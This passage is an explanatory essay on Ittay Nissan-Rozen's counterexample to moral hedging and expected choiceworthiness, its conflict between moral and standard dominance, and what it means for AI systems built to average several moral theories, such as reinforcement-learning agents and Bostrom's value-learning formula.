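# Ittay Nissan-Rozen's objection to moral hedging and what it means for AI systems that act under moral uncertainty

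## Moral uncertainty and the values given to a machine

Moral uncertainty is uncertainty about which moral theory or moral judgement is correct, and someone can have it even when they know all the relevant facts. A popular view of how to choose under moral uncertainty is that an agent should weigh each theory's verdict by how likely the theory is to be right and by how much is at stake if it is, then take the option with the best total. In *Against Moral Hedging*, Ittay Nissan-Rozen (2015) presents a counterexample to this rule and to a wider family of similar rules. He attributes the failure to the false assumption that one can meaningfully compare amounts of value across moral theories. His argument is also relevant to AI, because some proposals would have a machine weigh moral theories in roughly this way.

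Nissan-Rozen is a philosopher at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, where he heads the PPE program. The university's profile page, *Prof. Ittay Nissan-Rozen*, lists his main fields as decision theory, formal epistemology, formal ethics and philosophy of science. His publication list on PhilPeople, a directory of philosophers, had no title on AI in June 2026, so any application of his argument to machines is an inference from it rather than his own claim.

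### Facts, morals and the weighted sum

A doctor named Susan has a patient with one of two conditions, each equally likely. Drug A cures the first condition but kills a patient who has the second, and drug C does the reverse. Drug B almost completely cures either. Susan's uncertainty is *descriptive* because a fact about the patient's body would settle it. The case comes from William MacAskill and Toby Ord's *Why Maximize Expected Choice-Worthiness?* (2018), which also describes a man named Michael with £20 to spend. Michael can eat out, or he can eat at home and buy four bed nets that would protect eight children against malaria. He knows exactly what the money would do, but he doesn't know how much he owes to distant strangers, and learning more about malaria wouldn't settle that.

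To say what Michael should do, MacAskill and Ord need two quantities. A *credence* is a degree of belief, expressed as a probability, and Michael has one in each moral theory he takes seriously. *Choiceworthiness* is the strength of the reasons for an option under a given theory, expressed where possible as a number. (Nissan-Rozen's term is "moral value".) The rule of maximizing expected choiceworthiness, or MEC, multiplies the two and adds up the products. For an option *a* and theories T₁, T₂ and so on, with C for credence and CW for choiceworthiness:

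EC(*a*) = Σᵢ C(Tᵢ) × CWᵢ(*a*)

The agent then picks the option with the highest EC. For example, a diner might be fairly sure, but not certain, that animals don't matter morally. The numbers are invented.

| | Animals do not count (credence 0.8) | Animals count (credence 0.2) | Expected choiceworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eat meat | 1 | −20 | 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−20) = −3.2 |
| Eat vegetables | 0 | 0 | 0 |

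Under MEC, the diner should choose the vegetables, even though the diner thinks the meat is four times as likely to be harmless as not. The less probable theory determines the choice because the stakes are much larger if it is true. This is *moral hedging*, in which the sizes of the values affect the choice as well as the credences. A diner who followed the more probable theory would eat the meat.

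The result depends on the −20. This figure expresses an *intertheoretic comparison*, a statement of how an amount of value under one moral theory compares with an amount under another. Here, the comparison is that eating meat is twenty times as bad under the second theory as it is good under the first. If the figure were less negative than −4, the calculation would favor eating meat.

### Gambles, and where the numbers come from

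Moral theories can agree about how bad every outcome is and still disagree about gambles. In Nissan-Rozen's example, one act leads to one death for certain and another carries a 1% chance of 100 deaths, so the average number of deaths is one in both cases. Someone who is risk-neutral about deaths finds the two acts equally bad. Someone risk-averse finds the gamble worse because of the possible catastrophe, and someone risk-seeking finds it better because there is a 99% chance that nobody dies. A *risk attitude* is this disposition to value a gamble below, at or above the average value of its outcomes. A person who knows the odds can still be unsure which risk attitude is morally right, and this is also a form of moral uncertainty.

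In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed how to put such attitudes into numbers. They proved that if a ranking of gambles meets a few consistency conditions, it has a numerical scale on which the value of every gamble equals the average value of its outcomes. One of these conditions is that mixing two gambles with the same third gamble, in the same proportion, never reverses their order. The scale is called a von Neumann–Morgenstern value function, or *vNM value function*.

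Building one for a risk-averse theory takes three steps. First, we give "no deaths" the value 0 and "one death" the value −1. Next, we find the probability of 100 deaths that is as bad, according to the theory, as one certain death; suppose it is 0.5%. Then 0.005 times the value of 100 deaths must equal −1, so 100 deaths has the value −200. The gamble in Nissan-Rozen's example, a 1% chance of 100 deaths, now has the value 0.01 × (−200) = −2. This is worse than the certain death at −1, as a risk-averse theory requires, because the value given to 100 deaths now includes the aversion to risk. For a risk-neutral theory, the same procedure gives 100 deaths the value −100, and the two acts are equally bad.

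But the first step was a free choice, because any other zero point and unit would have represented the same ranking just as well, much as Celsius and Fahrenheit represent the same temperatures. In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) call such scales interval scales and state the general rule that if CW represents a theory, then so does *k* × CW + *c*, for any number *c* and any positive number *k*.

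This freedom doesn't affect rankings within a theory, but it can change which option MEC picks when it combines theories. Suppose the diner divides all the numbers in the "animals count" column by ten. Every ranking under that theory stays the same, including every ranking of gambles. But eating meat now scores −2 in that column, the weighted sum is 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4, and MEC picks the meat. (Adding a constant to a column doesn't change MEC's choice, since every option gains the same amount.) MEC therefore requires an exchange rate between the units of the two theories, and the vNM construction doesn't supply one. Nissan-Rozen argues that no meaningful rate exists.

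### The case for averaging

MacAskill and Ord defend MEC only when every theory being considered gives values on at least an interval scale and those values can be compared between theories. Where either condition fails, they accept that expected choiceworthiness is undefined and the rule doesn't apply. The later book handles many of these cases separately, partly with methods modelled on voting.

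Within these limits, their main argument is that moral uncertainty should be treated like descriptive uncertainty. If Susan gave her patient drug C and it happened to work, she would still have been reckless, because she ran a 50% risk of killing him. In a second case, Susan has two patients, a woman named Anne and a chimpanzee named Charlotte, and a single vial of medicine. Giving all of it to Anne yields 50 units of welfare for Anne and none for Charlotte. Giving all of it to Charlotte yields 100 for Charlotte and none for Anne. Splitting it yields 49 for each. Susan knows these outcomes, but she is evenly divided between the view that a chimpanzee's welfare counts for nothing and the view that it counts as much as a human's.

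Treating Anne alone is worth 50 on either view, so its expected choiceworthiness is 50. Treating Charlotte alone is worth 0 on one view and 100 on the other, which also averages 50. Splitting is worth 49 or 98, an average of 73.5. Splitting is not the best option on either view, so a rule of choosing the option most likely to be right would never select it. Yet MacAskill and Ord think any other choice would be morally reckless, for the same reason that choosing drug C was reckless. If moral and factual uncertainty call for the same sort of caution, it is natural to apply the same rule to both, and the usual rule for factual uncertainty is to maximize expected value.

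The example is persuasive, but its two views share a scale because both measure Anne's welfare in the same units and differ only over whether to add Charlotte's. A theory based on duties and one based on total welfare have no obvious shared part like this. The example also supports considering the size of the differences between options more than it supports averaging. Splitting the drug would also win under a rule that minimizes the largest possible shortfall, since it falls at most 2 short of the best option, while each of the others may fall 50 short.

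MacAskill and Ord also leave descriptive uncertainty out of their examples, for simplicity, but Nissan-Rozen's counterexample requires both moral and descriptive uncertainty. It is a choice in which *moral dominance* conflicts with *standard dominance*. Moral dominance is the principle that you should prefer x to y if every moral theory you give credence to ranks x above y. Standard dominance is the principle that you should prefer x to y now if you would prefer x whatever the facts turn out to be.

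### Why designers of AI took an interest

The philosopher Nick Bostrom described the problem for machines in *Superintelligence* (2014). A machine that acts on its own in many kinds of situation needs some way to rank outcomes, and its programmers cannot list a verdict for every case in advance. They would have to give it a general standard of value, or a way of learning one. But no moral theory has the support of a majority of philosophers, so a team that builds in a single theory will quite likely make a mistake, and a powerful enough machine could make that mistake permanent.

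One way around this is to give the machine several candidate value functions, assign each a probability, and have it maximize their probability-weighted average. That is MEC or something very close to it. In 2009, Bostrom sketched another approach, from work with Ord, called a *moral parliament*. Imagined delegates bargain and vote on behalf of the moral theories, and each theory gets seats in proportion to the credence it has.

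Researchers still work on designs that explicitly average across moral theories. *Accounting for Context* (2026) starts with an aggregate of several ethical theories' choiceworthiness, weighted by credence in each theory, to align an AI agent's utility function. Anyone who builds such a system has to settle at least four questions.

The list of theories matters because leaving one out changes the sum. Under some rules, it even matters whether two similar theories are counted as one or two. MacAskill and Ord imagine a woman, Sophie, with 60% credence in utilitarianism and 40% in a theory that forbids killing one person to save ten. If she follows her most probable theory, she kills. If she then realizes that her utilitarianism was really two slightly different versions, each with 30% credence, under the same rule she must refrain. MEC avoids this problem because the two versions together contribute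 as much to the sum as the single theory did.

MacAskill and colleagues leave open whether the right credences are those an agent has or those it ought to have. *Accounting for Context* instead uses credences to represent the relative proportions of people in a group who favour each theory. These proportions are not probabilities that the theories are right, so an argument about what a rational believer should do may not apply to them. The paper also proposes adjusting the credences on the fly, on the ground that consequentialist theories, which judge acts by their results, fare badly when resources are limited. The adjusted credences therefore partly reflect how usable each theory is.

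The designer must also choose a scale for each theory, which means choosing the exchange rates that the diner's example depended on. The last choice is how to combine the theories, which could be by a sum, a vote, a bargain or a lottery. Nissan-Rozen's objection concerns these last two choices, so a designer with an ideal list of theories and flawless credences could still face it.

### Values in written form

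In 2026, the leading developers write long documents in ordinary language and train models on them, rather than specifying values this way. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, from October 2026, reorganizes the company's account of how its models should behave around five values. The models should be faithful to what people intend, keep harm to a minimum, be honest and transparent, respect human agency, and show care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI trains its models to respect the boundaries it sets, and a "chain of command" explains which instructions apply when they conflict. This chain ranks authorities and attaches no credence to any moral theory.

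Anthropic comes closer to the subject and explicitly mentions moral uncertainty. In the January 2026 text of *Claude's Constitution* (2026), it asks its model Claude not to adopt a fixed ethical framework, to take moral intuitions seriously as data even when they resist systematic justification, and to try to have "calibrated uncertainty across ethical and metaethical positions". The document describes handling moral uncertainty as itself an ethical challenge for Claude to navigate wisely. The web edition, as it stood in late November 2026, adds that the document plays a crucial role in training but that Claude's behaviour might not always reflect it.

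The January text contains no list of moral theories, no figures for choiceworthiness and no formula that combines them, although "calibrated uncertainty" sounds like credences and the text does speak of cost-benefit analysis. Anthropic does use numbers for descriptive uncertainty. Claude should imagine 1,000 different users who all send the same message, and should decline some tasks even if only one user in a million could do harm with them. For moral uncertainty, the text offers judgement, a strong presumption in favour of conventional behaviour and a few absolute prohibitions. These prohibitions work as "boundaries or filters on the space of acceptable actions", so Claude is not supposed to weigh them against anything.

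Nissan-Rozen's objection therefore applies directly only to systems with explicit credences and explicit values. A model trained on a document may well behave as though it traded one moral consideration against another, and an observer could perhaps fit weights to its choices. But those weights would only describe the behaviour, without showing that the model compares amounts of value across theories or that such a comparison means anything. The objection would apply directly if a developer had the same model score each option under utilitarianism and under a theory of duties, multiply the scores by credences and act on the total, because the program would then contain an exchange rate between the two theories that someone would have to defend.

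## A choice on which two principles of rationality conflict

Defenders of moral hedging can hold a strong thesis or a weak one. On the strong thesis, a rational agent who wants to act morally ought to maximize expected moral value, as MEC requires. On the weak thesis, the sizes of the moral values must make some difference to what the agent ought to do. Someone could accept the weak thesis without averaging moral values, for instance by giving extra weight to grave wrongs. Nissan-Rozen targets the weak thesis. Since the strong thesis implies it, a counterexample to the weak thesis defeats both.

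### Bob's choice

Bob gives equal credence to two moral theories, T1 and T2, and thinks two states of the world are equally likely. Act *l* leads to outcome A in state 1 and outcome B in state 2. Act *c* leads to outcome C in either state. T2 is risk-neutral, so it assigns *l* the average of the values of A and B. T1 is risk-averse and assigns a value of *p*² to a gamble that gives A with probability *p* and B otherwise.

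| | A | B | C (act *c*) | Even chance of A or B (act *l*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | 1 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.5² = 0.25 |
| T2 | 0 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.375 |

*c* scores higher than *l* under both theories, by 0.3 to 0.25 under T1 and by 0.6 to 0.5 under T2. Moral dominance therefore favours *c*, and so does MEC, by 0.45 to 0.375. But if Bob knew he was in state 1, *l* would give him A, which averages 0.5 across the two theories, while C averages 0.45. In state 2, *l* would give him B, which also averages 0.5. He would prefer *l* in either state, so standard dominance favours *l*.

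Nissan-Rozen adds that Bob will always want to reverse his choice once he learns the state. Neither theory has this effect by itself. A believer in T1 would regret choosing *c* in state 1 and be glad of it in state 2, and a believer in T2 would have the opposite reactions. Only Bob, who mixes the theories, can predict that he will want to switch in either state. If he starts with *l*, he should pay a small fee to swap it for *c* and then, on learning the state, pay another to swap back, which leaves him with *l* again and two fees poorer.

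The conflict also arises for rules that don't average. In state 1, T1 favours A over C by 0.7 and T2 favours C over A by 0.6. In state 2, T2 favours B over C by 0.4 and T1 favours C over B by 0.3. Any rule that sides with the larger difference when two theories are equally likely will therefore choose *l* in each state. Some rules do this only when one difference is much larger than the other, but the conflict arises for them too if the numbers are more extreme. Suppose each theory values a chance *p* of its best outcome at *p*¹⁰ and gives C the value 0.01. Both theories still rank *c* above *l*, which is worth only about 0.001 to each, but in each state one theory favours *l*'s outcome by 0.99 and the other favours C by 0.01.

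### The same ranking on another scale

A defender of MEC could object to the use of *p*². T1's ranking of gambles is consistent, so it has a vNM value function, on which a gamble is worth the average of its outcomes. Taking the square root of T1's numbers gives this function. A and B stay at 1 and 0, *l* rises from 0.25 to 0.5, and C rises from 0.3 to √0.3, or about 0.55. T2's numbers don't change. Across the two theories, *c* then averages about 0.57 and *l* averages 0.5. A and B also average 0.5 each, so C has the higher average in each state too, and the conflict disappears.

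Nissan-Rozen replies that this defense removes the comparison that hedging needs. A vNM function represents only a ranking, so we can multiply T1's new scale by five. A then averages 2.5 and C about 1.67, so Bob should prefer A in state 1, although he should have preferred C before the rescaling.

Changing the unit doesn't bring the original conflict back, though. On vNM scales *l* is always worth the average of A and B, so *c* cannot be better than *l* overall and also worse than both A and B. The unit also doesn't affect Bob's choice between *l* and *c*, because *c* is better on both theories. It matters only when the theories rank the options differently, as they do once Bob knows the state. So if the values are not of the vNM type, hedging makes two principles of rationality conflict. If they are, hedging is consistent, but its recommendations depend on a number that Nissan-Rozen considers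 meaningless.

### Three ways out

If we keep T1's original numbers, we can't keep moral dominance, standard dominance and the weak thesis together. If we give up moral dominance, Bob may choose *l* even though every theory he finds credible ranks *c* higher. If we give up standard dominance, he may choose *c* knowing that he will wish he hadn't. Nissan-Rozen prefers to drop the weak thesis. Then, in state 1, the equally credible theories rank A and C differently, and no fact settles whether 0.7 under T1 outweighs 0.6 under T2. Bob isn't required to prefer *l* in either state, so standard dominance doesn't apply and he can follow moral dominance and choose *c*.

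A rule can ignore the sizes of the values and still be inconsistent. Suppose there are three equally credible theories, all risk-neutral, and three equally likely states, with *l* bringing about a different outcome in each. Each theory assigns −10 to a different one of these outcomes and 1 to the other two, and all three theories assign 0 to C. Every theory ranks *c* first, because *l* averages about −2.7. Yet in each state, two of the three theories rank *l*'s outcome above C. A rule that follows the majority of credence would therefore choose *c* in advance but *l* in every state, which is the same problem Bob has. MEC avoids this problem because each of *l*'s outcomes also averages about −2.7 across the theories.

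So someone who gives up hedging still has to choose its replacement carefully. Following a single theory throughout avoids the conflict, and so does leaving some pairs of options unranked.

### Can a theory be cautious about value?

The argument works only if some theory, like T1, is risk-averse about moral value itself. Nissan-Rozen's example about deaths doesn't show that such a theory exists, because a theory can be risk-averse about *deaths* and still be risk-neutral about badness if it counts 100 deaths as more than 100 times as bad as one. Dietrich and Jabarian (2021), in *Decision Under Normative Uncertainty*, draw the same distinction for money. Most people would take an astronomical sum for certain over an even chance of double or nothing. That may be because the second fortune would add little to their lives, in which case their choice isn't evidence of how they treat risks to what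 they value.

Whether anyone can be risk-averse about value is an old dispute. The economist John Harsanyi took vNM utility to be value itself, which rules out T1's *p*². Amartya Sen objected that a vNM function is only one of infinitely many numerical representations of the same ranking, and need not measure how good anything is. Dietrich and Jabarian side with Sen, but they also give an argument that doesn't depend on his being right. Even if value must be of the vNM type, an agent may not know this, and a theory of choice under moral uncertainty should deal with the uncertainty the agent actually has. I find this hard to reject in Bob's case, since he needs only some credence in T1.

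The value scale would then need some source other than the ranking of gambles. Tarsney (2017), in *Rationality and Moral Risk*, a dissertation defending a moderate form of hedging, gives the example of classical utilitarianism, which starts from the pleasure minus pain in an outcome and derives from that which gambles to prefer. Nissan-Rozen, in a passage that Tarsney quotes, "cannot think of any plausible alternative" to treating moral value as a representation of moral rankings. If Nissan-Rozen is right, T1's original numbers are meaningless and the conflict between the dominance principles doesn't arise. But the conflict is meant as a problem for people who disagree with him on this point. Tarsney answers the charge of meaninglessness by giving theories a scale of their own, and any theory that is risk-averse on its own scale can then replace T1 in the example.

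The conflict doesn't require the theories to differ in their attitudes to risk. If T2 were as cautious as T1 and also gave C the value 0.3, each theory would rank *c* above *l*, 0.3 to 0.25, while *l* would be better in each state, 0.5 to 0.3. The difference between T1 and T2 matters because it leaves Bob without an agreed attitude to risk that he could apply to his moral uncertainty.

### Expected value of what?

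MEC treats the two kinds of uncertainty differently. Each theory first values the act as a gamble, using its own risk attitude, and MEC then takes a plain average over the theories. Dietrich and Jabarian call this Standard Expectationalism and set out three alternatives:

- Ex-Post Expectationalism looks up the value of each outcome under each theory and averages over all the combinations, so no theory ever gets to value a gamble.
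- Ex-Ante Expectationalism merges both kinds of uncertainty into one gamble over amounts of value. Each theory values that gamble, and the rule averages the results.
- Reverse Expectationalism takes one outcome at a time and treats the uncertainty about its value as a gamble. Each theory values that gamble, and the rule averages over theories and outcomes.

Their own illustration has two equally credible theories, both risk-averse. One option has a certain outcome, worth 4 under one theory and 0 under the other, so its only risk is moral. The other option has an even chance of an outcome that both theories value at 4 and an outcome that both value at 0, so its only risk is descriptive. Both theories value this second gamble at 1, although its outcomes average 2. The table gives the results for these options and for Bob. (For Bob, it assumes that T1 values any gamble by averaging the square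 roots of the values and squaring the result, which agrees with *p*².)

| Version | Moral risk only | Descriptive risk only | Bob's *l* | Bob's *c* | Bob chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 2 | 1 | 0.375 | 0.45 | *c* |
| Ex-Post | 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.45 | *l* |
| Ex-Ante | 1 | 1 | 0.375 | 0.444 | *c* |
| Reverse | 1 | 2 | 0.375 | 0.444 | *c* |

Standard Expectationalism always satisfies moral dominance, because an option that scores higher under every theory also has the higher average. Ex-Post Expectationalism always satisfies standard dominance, because it averages over outcomes. In Bob's case the two dominance principles conflict, so the two views recommend different options.

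Reverse Expectationalism avoids the conflict in this case but not in a slightly different one. It still favours *c* after Bob learns the state, because it treats the moral uncertainty about A or B as a risk and penalises it. But if C were worth 0.251 under T1 and 0.501 under T2, both theories would still rank *c* above *l*, while Reverse Expectationalism would favour *l* by 0.375 to about 0.371.

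Dietrich and Jabarian prove that all versions of expected value agree if and only if the agent is certain that value is of the vNM type. If every theory values gambles at their average, it makes no difference which uncertainty we deal with first, because an average of averages doesn't depend on how we group the items, provided we weight the groups correctly. Conversely, a single credible theory that departs from averaging is enough to make two versions disagree. They differ by the credence in that theory times the difference between its value for the gamble and the average value of the outcomes. For Bob's *l*, this is 0.5 × (0.5 − 0.25) = 0.125, which is the difference between 0.5 and 0.375.

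### A risk attitude for moral uncertainty

Choosing among these versions means choosing how to treat moral risk. One natural idea, which Dietrich and Jabarian call risk-impartiality, is that agents should adopt the risk attitude found in the theories they consider credible. If all those theories are risk-averse, the agent should be risk-averse about moral uncertainty too. Dietrich and Jabarian leave open what this requires of someone like Bob, who gives credence to both a risk-averse theory and a risk-neutral one.

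Tarsney discusses this situation using a case partly inspired by Nissan-Rozen's. George can have 100 units of lifetime wellbeing for certain, or a 10% chance of 2,500 units and otherwise nothing. He has 30% credence in a risk-neutral theory and 70% in a cautious one that averages the square roots of the payoffs. Tarsney puts the theories on a common scale by supposing that they assign the same value to a life with 100 units. The gamble is then worth 250 under the risk-neutral theory and 50 under the cautious one, while the safe option is worth 100 under both. If George averages these values, weighted by his credences, the gamble wins by 110 to 100. If he averages their square roots instead, the safe option wins by 10 to 9.69. To use either method, he has to assume an answer to the question he is unsure about, which is how to treat risk.

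Tarsney tentatively proposes that some weak principle binds every agent, whatever they believe, and that stronger rules apply only when the agent's theories agree on them. One candidate for the weak principle is stochastic dominance, which rules out an option if some alternative is at least as likely to reach any given level of value and more likely to reach at least one level.

This seems to handle Bob's case rather well. If he compares the theories' verdicts on the two acts, *c* stochastically dominates *l*, since its possible values are 0.3 and 0.6 against 0.25 and 0.5. Once he learns the state, neither option dominates, because A has an even chance of yielding 1, which C cannot yield, and C is certain to yield at least 0.3, which A might not. No stronger rule applies either, since T1's square roots favour C and T2's plain average favours A. Bob chooses *c* and is not then required to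 switch. He avoids the conflict without calling comparisons between theories meaningless, but he gets no guidance in many cases where the theories differ about risk.

Makins (2025), in *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty*, thinks MEC should use how much the agent would desire an option supposing a theory were true, rather than how much value the theory assigns to it. Bob's numbers would then all measure his own desires, which puts them on a single scale. But he still has to decide whether to adopt T1's risk aversion when he supposes T1 true. If he doesn't, he may choose *l* even though both theories rank another option above it.

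### Which dominance principle should give way?

The argument for standard dominance is that Bob will otherwise predictably reverse his choice, which could cost him fees. Moral dominance is supported by the fact that moral theories already include ways of dealing with descriptive uncertainty. Tarsney argues that an agent may therefore take each theory's verdict on an option as given, without considering every combination of facts and theories. Under T1, *l* is objectionable because it might lead to B. Bob overlooks that risk if he reasons one state at a time, because the outcome of *l* is certain within each state.

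Tarsney also doubts that dominance is fundamental. A rational agent is almost never certain that one option is at least as good as another, so dominance arguments matter mainly as approximations to some more general rule. If Bob gave 1% credence to a third theory that slightly favoured *l*, moral dominance would not strictly apply to him. That would do little to defend MEC, because if Bob followed it he would still choose *c* in advance and *l* in each state, and he would still face the fees.

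Bob's case therefore refutes MacAskill and Ord's formula, Standard Expectationalism, which violates standard dominance whenever Bob's numbers are admissible. Dietrich and Jabarian show that the broader advice to "maximize expected value" is underspecified, but filling in the details differently doesn't avoid the problem, because the alternatives violate moral dominance either in Bob's case or in a slightly modified version of it. A defender of MEC can still insist on vNM values, but this defense depends on whether the exchange rate between theories is meaningful.

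A theorem of Harsanyi's makes that option more attractive than it may sound. As Dietrich and Jabarian recount it, if a society and its members all rank gambles consistently, and the society respects unanimous preferences, then its vNM function is a weighted sum of its members' vNM functions. If we replace the members with theories and the society with Bob, respect for unanimity becomes moral dominance. To respect moral dominance and also rank every gamble consistently, Bob has to act on some fixed set of weights, even if he gives all the weight to one theory. The theorem doesn't determine which weights he should use, or imply that they measure how value under T1 compares with value under T2. Bob could therefore hedge consistently while agreeing with Nissan-Rozen that neither rationality nor morality requires the particular rate at which he hedges.

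## Machines that add up the values of several theories

Ecoffet and Lehman (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, wrote what they describe as the first concrete implementation of moral uncertainty in machine learning. Their starting point is reinforcement learning, in which an agent acts, receives a number called a reward after each step, and gradually learns a policy (a rule for picking actions) that collects as much reward as possible. They replace the single reward with one choiceworthiness function for each moral theory. Wᵢ(s, a, s′) is the choiceworthiness, under theory i, of taking action *a* in situation s and ending up in situation s′. Each theory also has a credence Cᵢ, which the designer fixes in advance, perhaps from a survey of the people affected. The MEC reward is then

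R(s, a, s′) = Σᵢ Cᵢ × Wᵢ(s, a, s′)

and any ordinary training method can maximize it.

Ecoffet and Lehman tried this in a gridworld, a simulated environment made of squares. A runaway trolley rolls towards X people, and the agent can reach a switch that diverts it onto a track with one bystander. In their version, utilitarianism counts everyone harmed, while deontology counts only the harm the agent causes. A third, "boosted" theory is the same deontology with its numbers multiplied by ten.

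| | Divert the trolley | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | −1 | −X |
| Deontology | −1 | 0 |
| Boosted deontology | −10 | 0 |

The two versions of deontology rank every option and every gamble identically, but the trained agents behaved differently depending on which one the reward contained. With ten people on the track, diverting the trolley has the higher total once the credence in utilitarianism passes 10% if the other theory is plain deontology, or about 53% if it is the boosted version. Ecoffet and Lehman conclude that there is no fact of the matter about which version has the right scale. Nissan-Rozen makes the same complaint, though Ecoffet and Lehman don't cite him.

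### A pool of utility functions

Bostrom's proposal for machines that learn their values has nearly the same form. Petersen (2020), in *Machines learning values*, gives the formula as

Û(w) = Σᵢ Uᵢ(w) × P(ν(Uᵢ) | w)

Here w is a possible world, each Uᵢ is a candidate utility function that scores worlds, and ν(Uᵢ) is the statement that Uᵢ meets some fixed "value criterion". A system that is 3% confident in U₁ and 17% confident in U₂ scores w at 0.03 × U₁(w) + 0.17 × U₂(w), plus similar terms for the other candidates. Bostrom adapted the idea from Daniel Dewey. In a 2011 passage quoted in LessWrong's *Value Learning*, Dewey suggested that designers give an agent "a pool of possible utility functions" with a probability for each.

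One of Bostrom's examples of a value criterion is to realize whatever values someone has described in a sealed envelope. The uncertainty is then descriptive, since opening the envelope would settle it, but the problem of scale remains. If the envelope may contain either of two rankings, the system still needs a way to compare how much is at stake under each.

Bostrom's formula requires a designer to justify the zero point of each theory's values as well as the units, while MEC requires only the units. Ecoffet and Lehman's credences are fixed, so adding a constant to all of one theory's values changes nothing. In Bostrom's formula the probabilities depend on the world, and the machine's own acts may affect them. Suppose the criterion for the correct function is what people would find most rewarding. One act would leave people with tastes that fit U₁, another would leave them with tastes that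 fit U₂, and each act scores 5 on the function that would then be correct, so the acts tie. If the designer adds 100 to every value of U₁, no ranking under U₁ changes, but the first act now scores 105 and the second still scores 5. Petersen describes a related danger, which he calls "thinkful wishing", in which a system that adjusts its goals in light of its picture of the world is under pressure to end up with goals that are easy to satisfy.

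### Where the averaging happens

Ecoffet and Lehman assume that every theory's ranking satisfies the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions, and they use the corresponding scale. Bob's conflict between the two dominance principles therefore cannot arise.

If a designer instead enters T1's original numbers, training maximizes the average reward, which is 0.5 for the risky act *l* and 0.45 for *c*, so the agent learns to choose *l*. The computation omits T1's rule for valuing gambles, because each reward depends only on what actually happens, while T1's caution concerns the other outcomes that were possible. Bostrom's formula has the same effect, since each Uᵢ scores worlds rather than gambles.

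To respect T1's caution, the program would have to value the whole gamble under each theory before averaging across the theories. It would then choose *c*. Keeping a separate estimate for each theory isn't enough, because reinforcement learning normally estimates the *expected* sum of future rewards, which is already risk-neutral. A programmer therefore chooses between the two dominance principles by deciding where in the code to take the average, and could easily do so without noticing.

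Reinforcement learning also adds up value over time, which the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions don't require. Take a theory that gives one death the value −1 and 100 deaths the value −200. If the deaths happen one by one and the program subtracts 1 for each, the total is only −100. To represent the theory correctly, the program has to keep count of the deaths so far and subtract more for later ones.

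### Can anything fix the exchange rate?

With vNM values, the remaining problem is scale. In vNM form, T1's values for A, B and C are 1, 0 and about 0.55, and T2's are 0, 1 and 0.6. If T1's values are multiplied by *k* and T2's are left unchanged, a machine with Bob's even credences that could bring about any of the three directly would choose B when *k* is below about 0.73, C when *k* is between 0.73 and 1.33, and A when *k* is higher.

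Tarsney argues in *Intertheoretic Value Comparison* that some pairs of theories can be put on a common scale. In his example, Clara is certain that pleasure has value but unsure whether beauty does. One of her theories values only pleasure, and the other values pleasure and beauty at a definite rate of exchange. If both theories assign the same value to a unit of pleasure, that unit can serve as the common measure. Suppose Clara has 60% credence in the first theory and 40% in the second, and let a unit of beauty be the amount that the second theory values as much as one unit of pleasure. An option that yields 3 units of pleasure and 4 of beauty then has an expected value of 3 + 0.4 × 4 = 4.6, more than the 4 from an option with 4 units of pleasure and no beauty. Even theories with nothing in common, such as one that values only pleasure and one that values only knowledge, become comparable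 if Clara gives some credence to a third theory that values both.

Tarsney calls a group of theories linked in this way a comparability class. He concedes that these classes may be limited, but he thinks we should not stop hedging between theories that can be compared just because others can't be. He also admits that two theories can both value pleasure and still differ about how much it matters. For example, someone might accept the pleasure-only theory as an objective truth about value, but accept the wider theory only on the assumption that morality comes down to what people happen to care about.

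Nissan-Rozen takes moral values to represent rankings and nothing more, so Clara's case doesn't quite refute him. Neither of her rankings includes the fact that a unit of pleasure is worth the same under both theories. But the case does show how much we have to give up to accept his position, since Clara seems to have no doubts about the value of pleasure. If theories have content beyond their rankings, as Tarsney believes, that content can fix a rate of exchange between them. Susan's choice between Anne and the chimpanzee is a case of this kind. A rate is harder to find for the trolley agent, because utilitarianism and deontology object to harming the bystander for different reasons.

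Ecoffet and Lehman raise the possibility that a common scale is merely difficult to find. Researchers could ask experts for choiceworthiness values directly. They could also ask what an agent should do in various states of moral uncertainty and infer the scale from the answers, an approach for which Ecoffet and Lehman cite the philosopher Riedener. But the same answer can reflect different scales, depending on the expert's credences. An expert who is indifferent about diverting the trolley when X is ten may have 50% credence in utilitarianism and think that causing one harm is as bad as failing to prevent nine. Or the expert may have 10% credence in utilitarianism and think the two kinds of harm equally bad. Researchers therefore need an independent measure of credence to infer the scale. Even then, they would know how the expert trades the theories off but not what makes that trade-off correct.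 Tarsney makes this criticism of an earlier proposal by Ross to work backwards from judgements about what it would be rational to do.

Makins proposes comparing theories by how strongly an agent would desire an option supposing each theory were true. This at least explains what an exchange rate between the theories' values would measure. For a machine, the desires would presumably be those of its designers or users. The rate would then be a real fact about those people, but it would differ from person to person.

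### Trying to do without a rate

Under Harsanyi's theorem, a consistent agent that respects unanimity among the theories must give them fixed weights, which limits how far a designer can avoid choosing those weights. In *Hail Mary, Value Porosity, and Utility Diversification*, Bostrom (2014) suggests that if nobody can agree on the right values for a superintelligence, its builders might combine the leading candidates in one "mixture utility function". He argues that a system with vast resources could satisfy many human values using a small share of them, so giving the right values some weight matters more than giving them all of it.

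He devised his formula for adding a side value to a main one, and offers it as one way to build a mixture. Leaving out a very small extra term, and assuming that the main value U₁ isn't negative, it is

U = U₁ × (1 + γU₂)

where U₂ runs from 0 to 1 and γ regulates its importance. Because the formula multiplies, rescaling U₁ rescales every total equally and leaves the choice unchanged. The designer needs a meaningful zero for U₁ and a value for γ, but no exchange rate between units.

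However, the formula can violate moral dominance. Suppose γ is 0.1 and the choice is between a gamble, with an even chance of scoring 1 on both values or 0 on both, and a certain 0.51 on both. The certain option has the higher expected score on each value, 0.51 against 0.5. But the formula ranks the gamble higher, at 0.55 against about 0.536, because it adds a bonus when both values are high together. By Harsanyi's theorem, any consistent alternative to a weighted sum must in some case contradict a ranking on which all the values agree.

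### Variance voting

Ecoffet and Lehman's own answer to the problem of scale starts from a principle they call *proportional say*: a theory's influence should depend on its credence and not on the size of its numbers. Their method of *variance voting*, which builds on earlier work by MacAskill and Owen Cotton-Barratt, works as follows:

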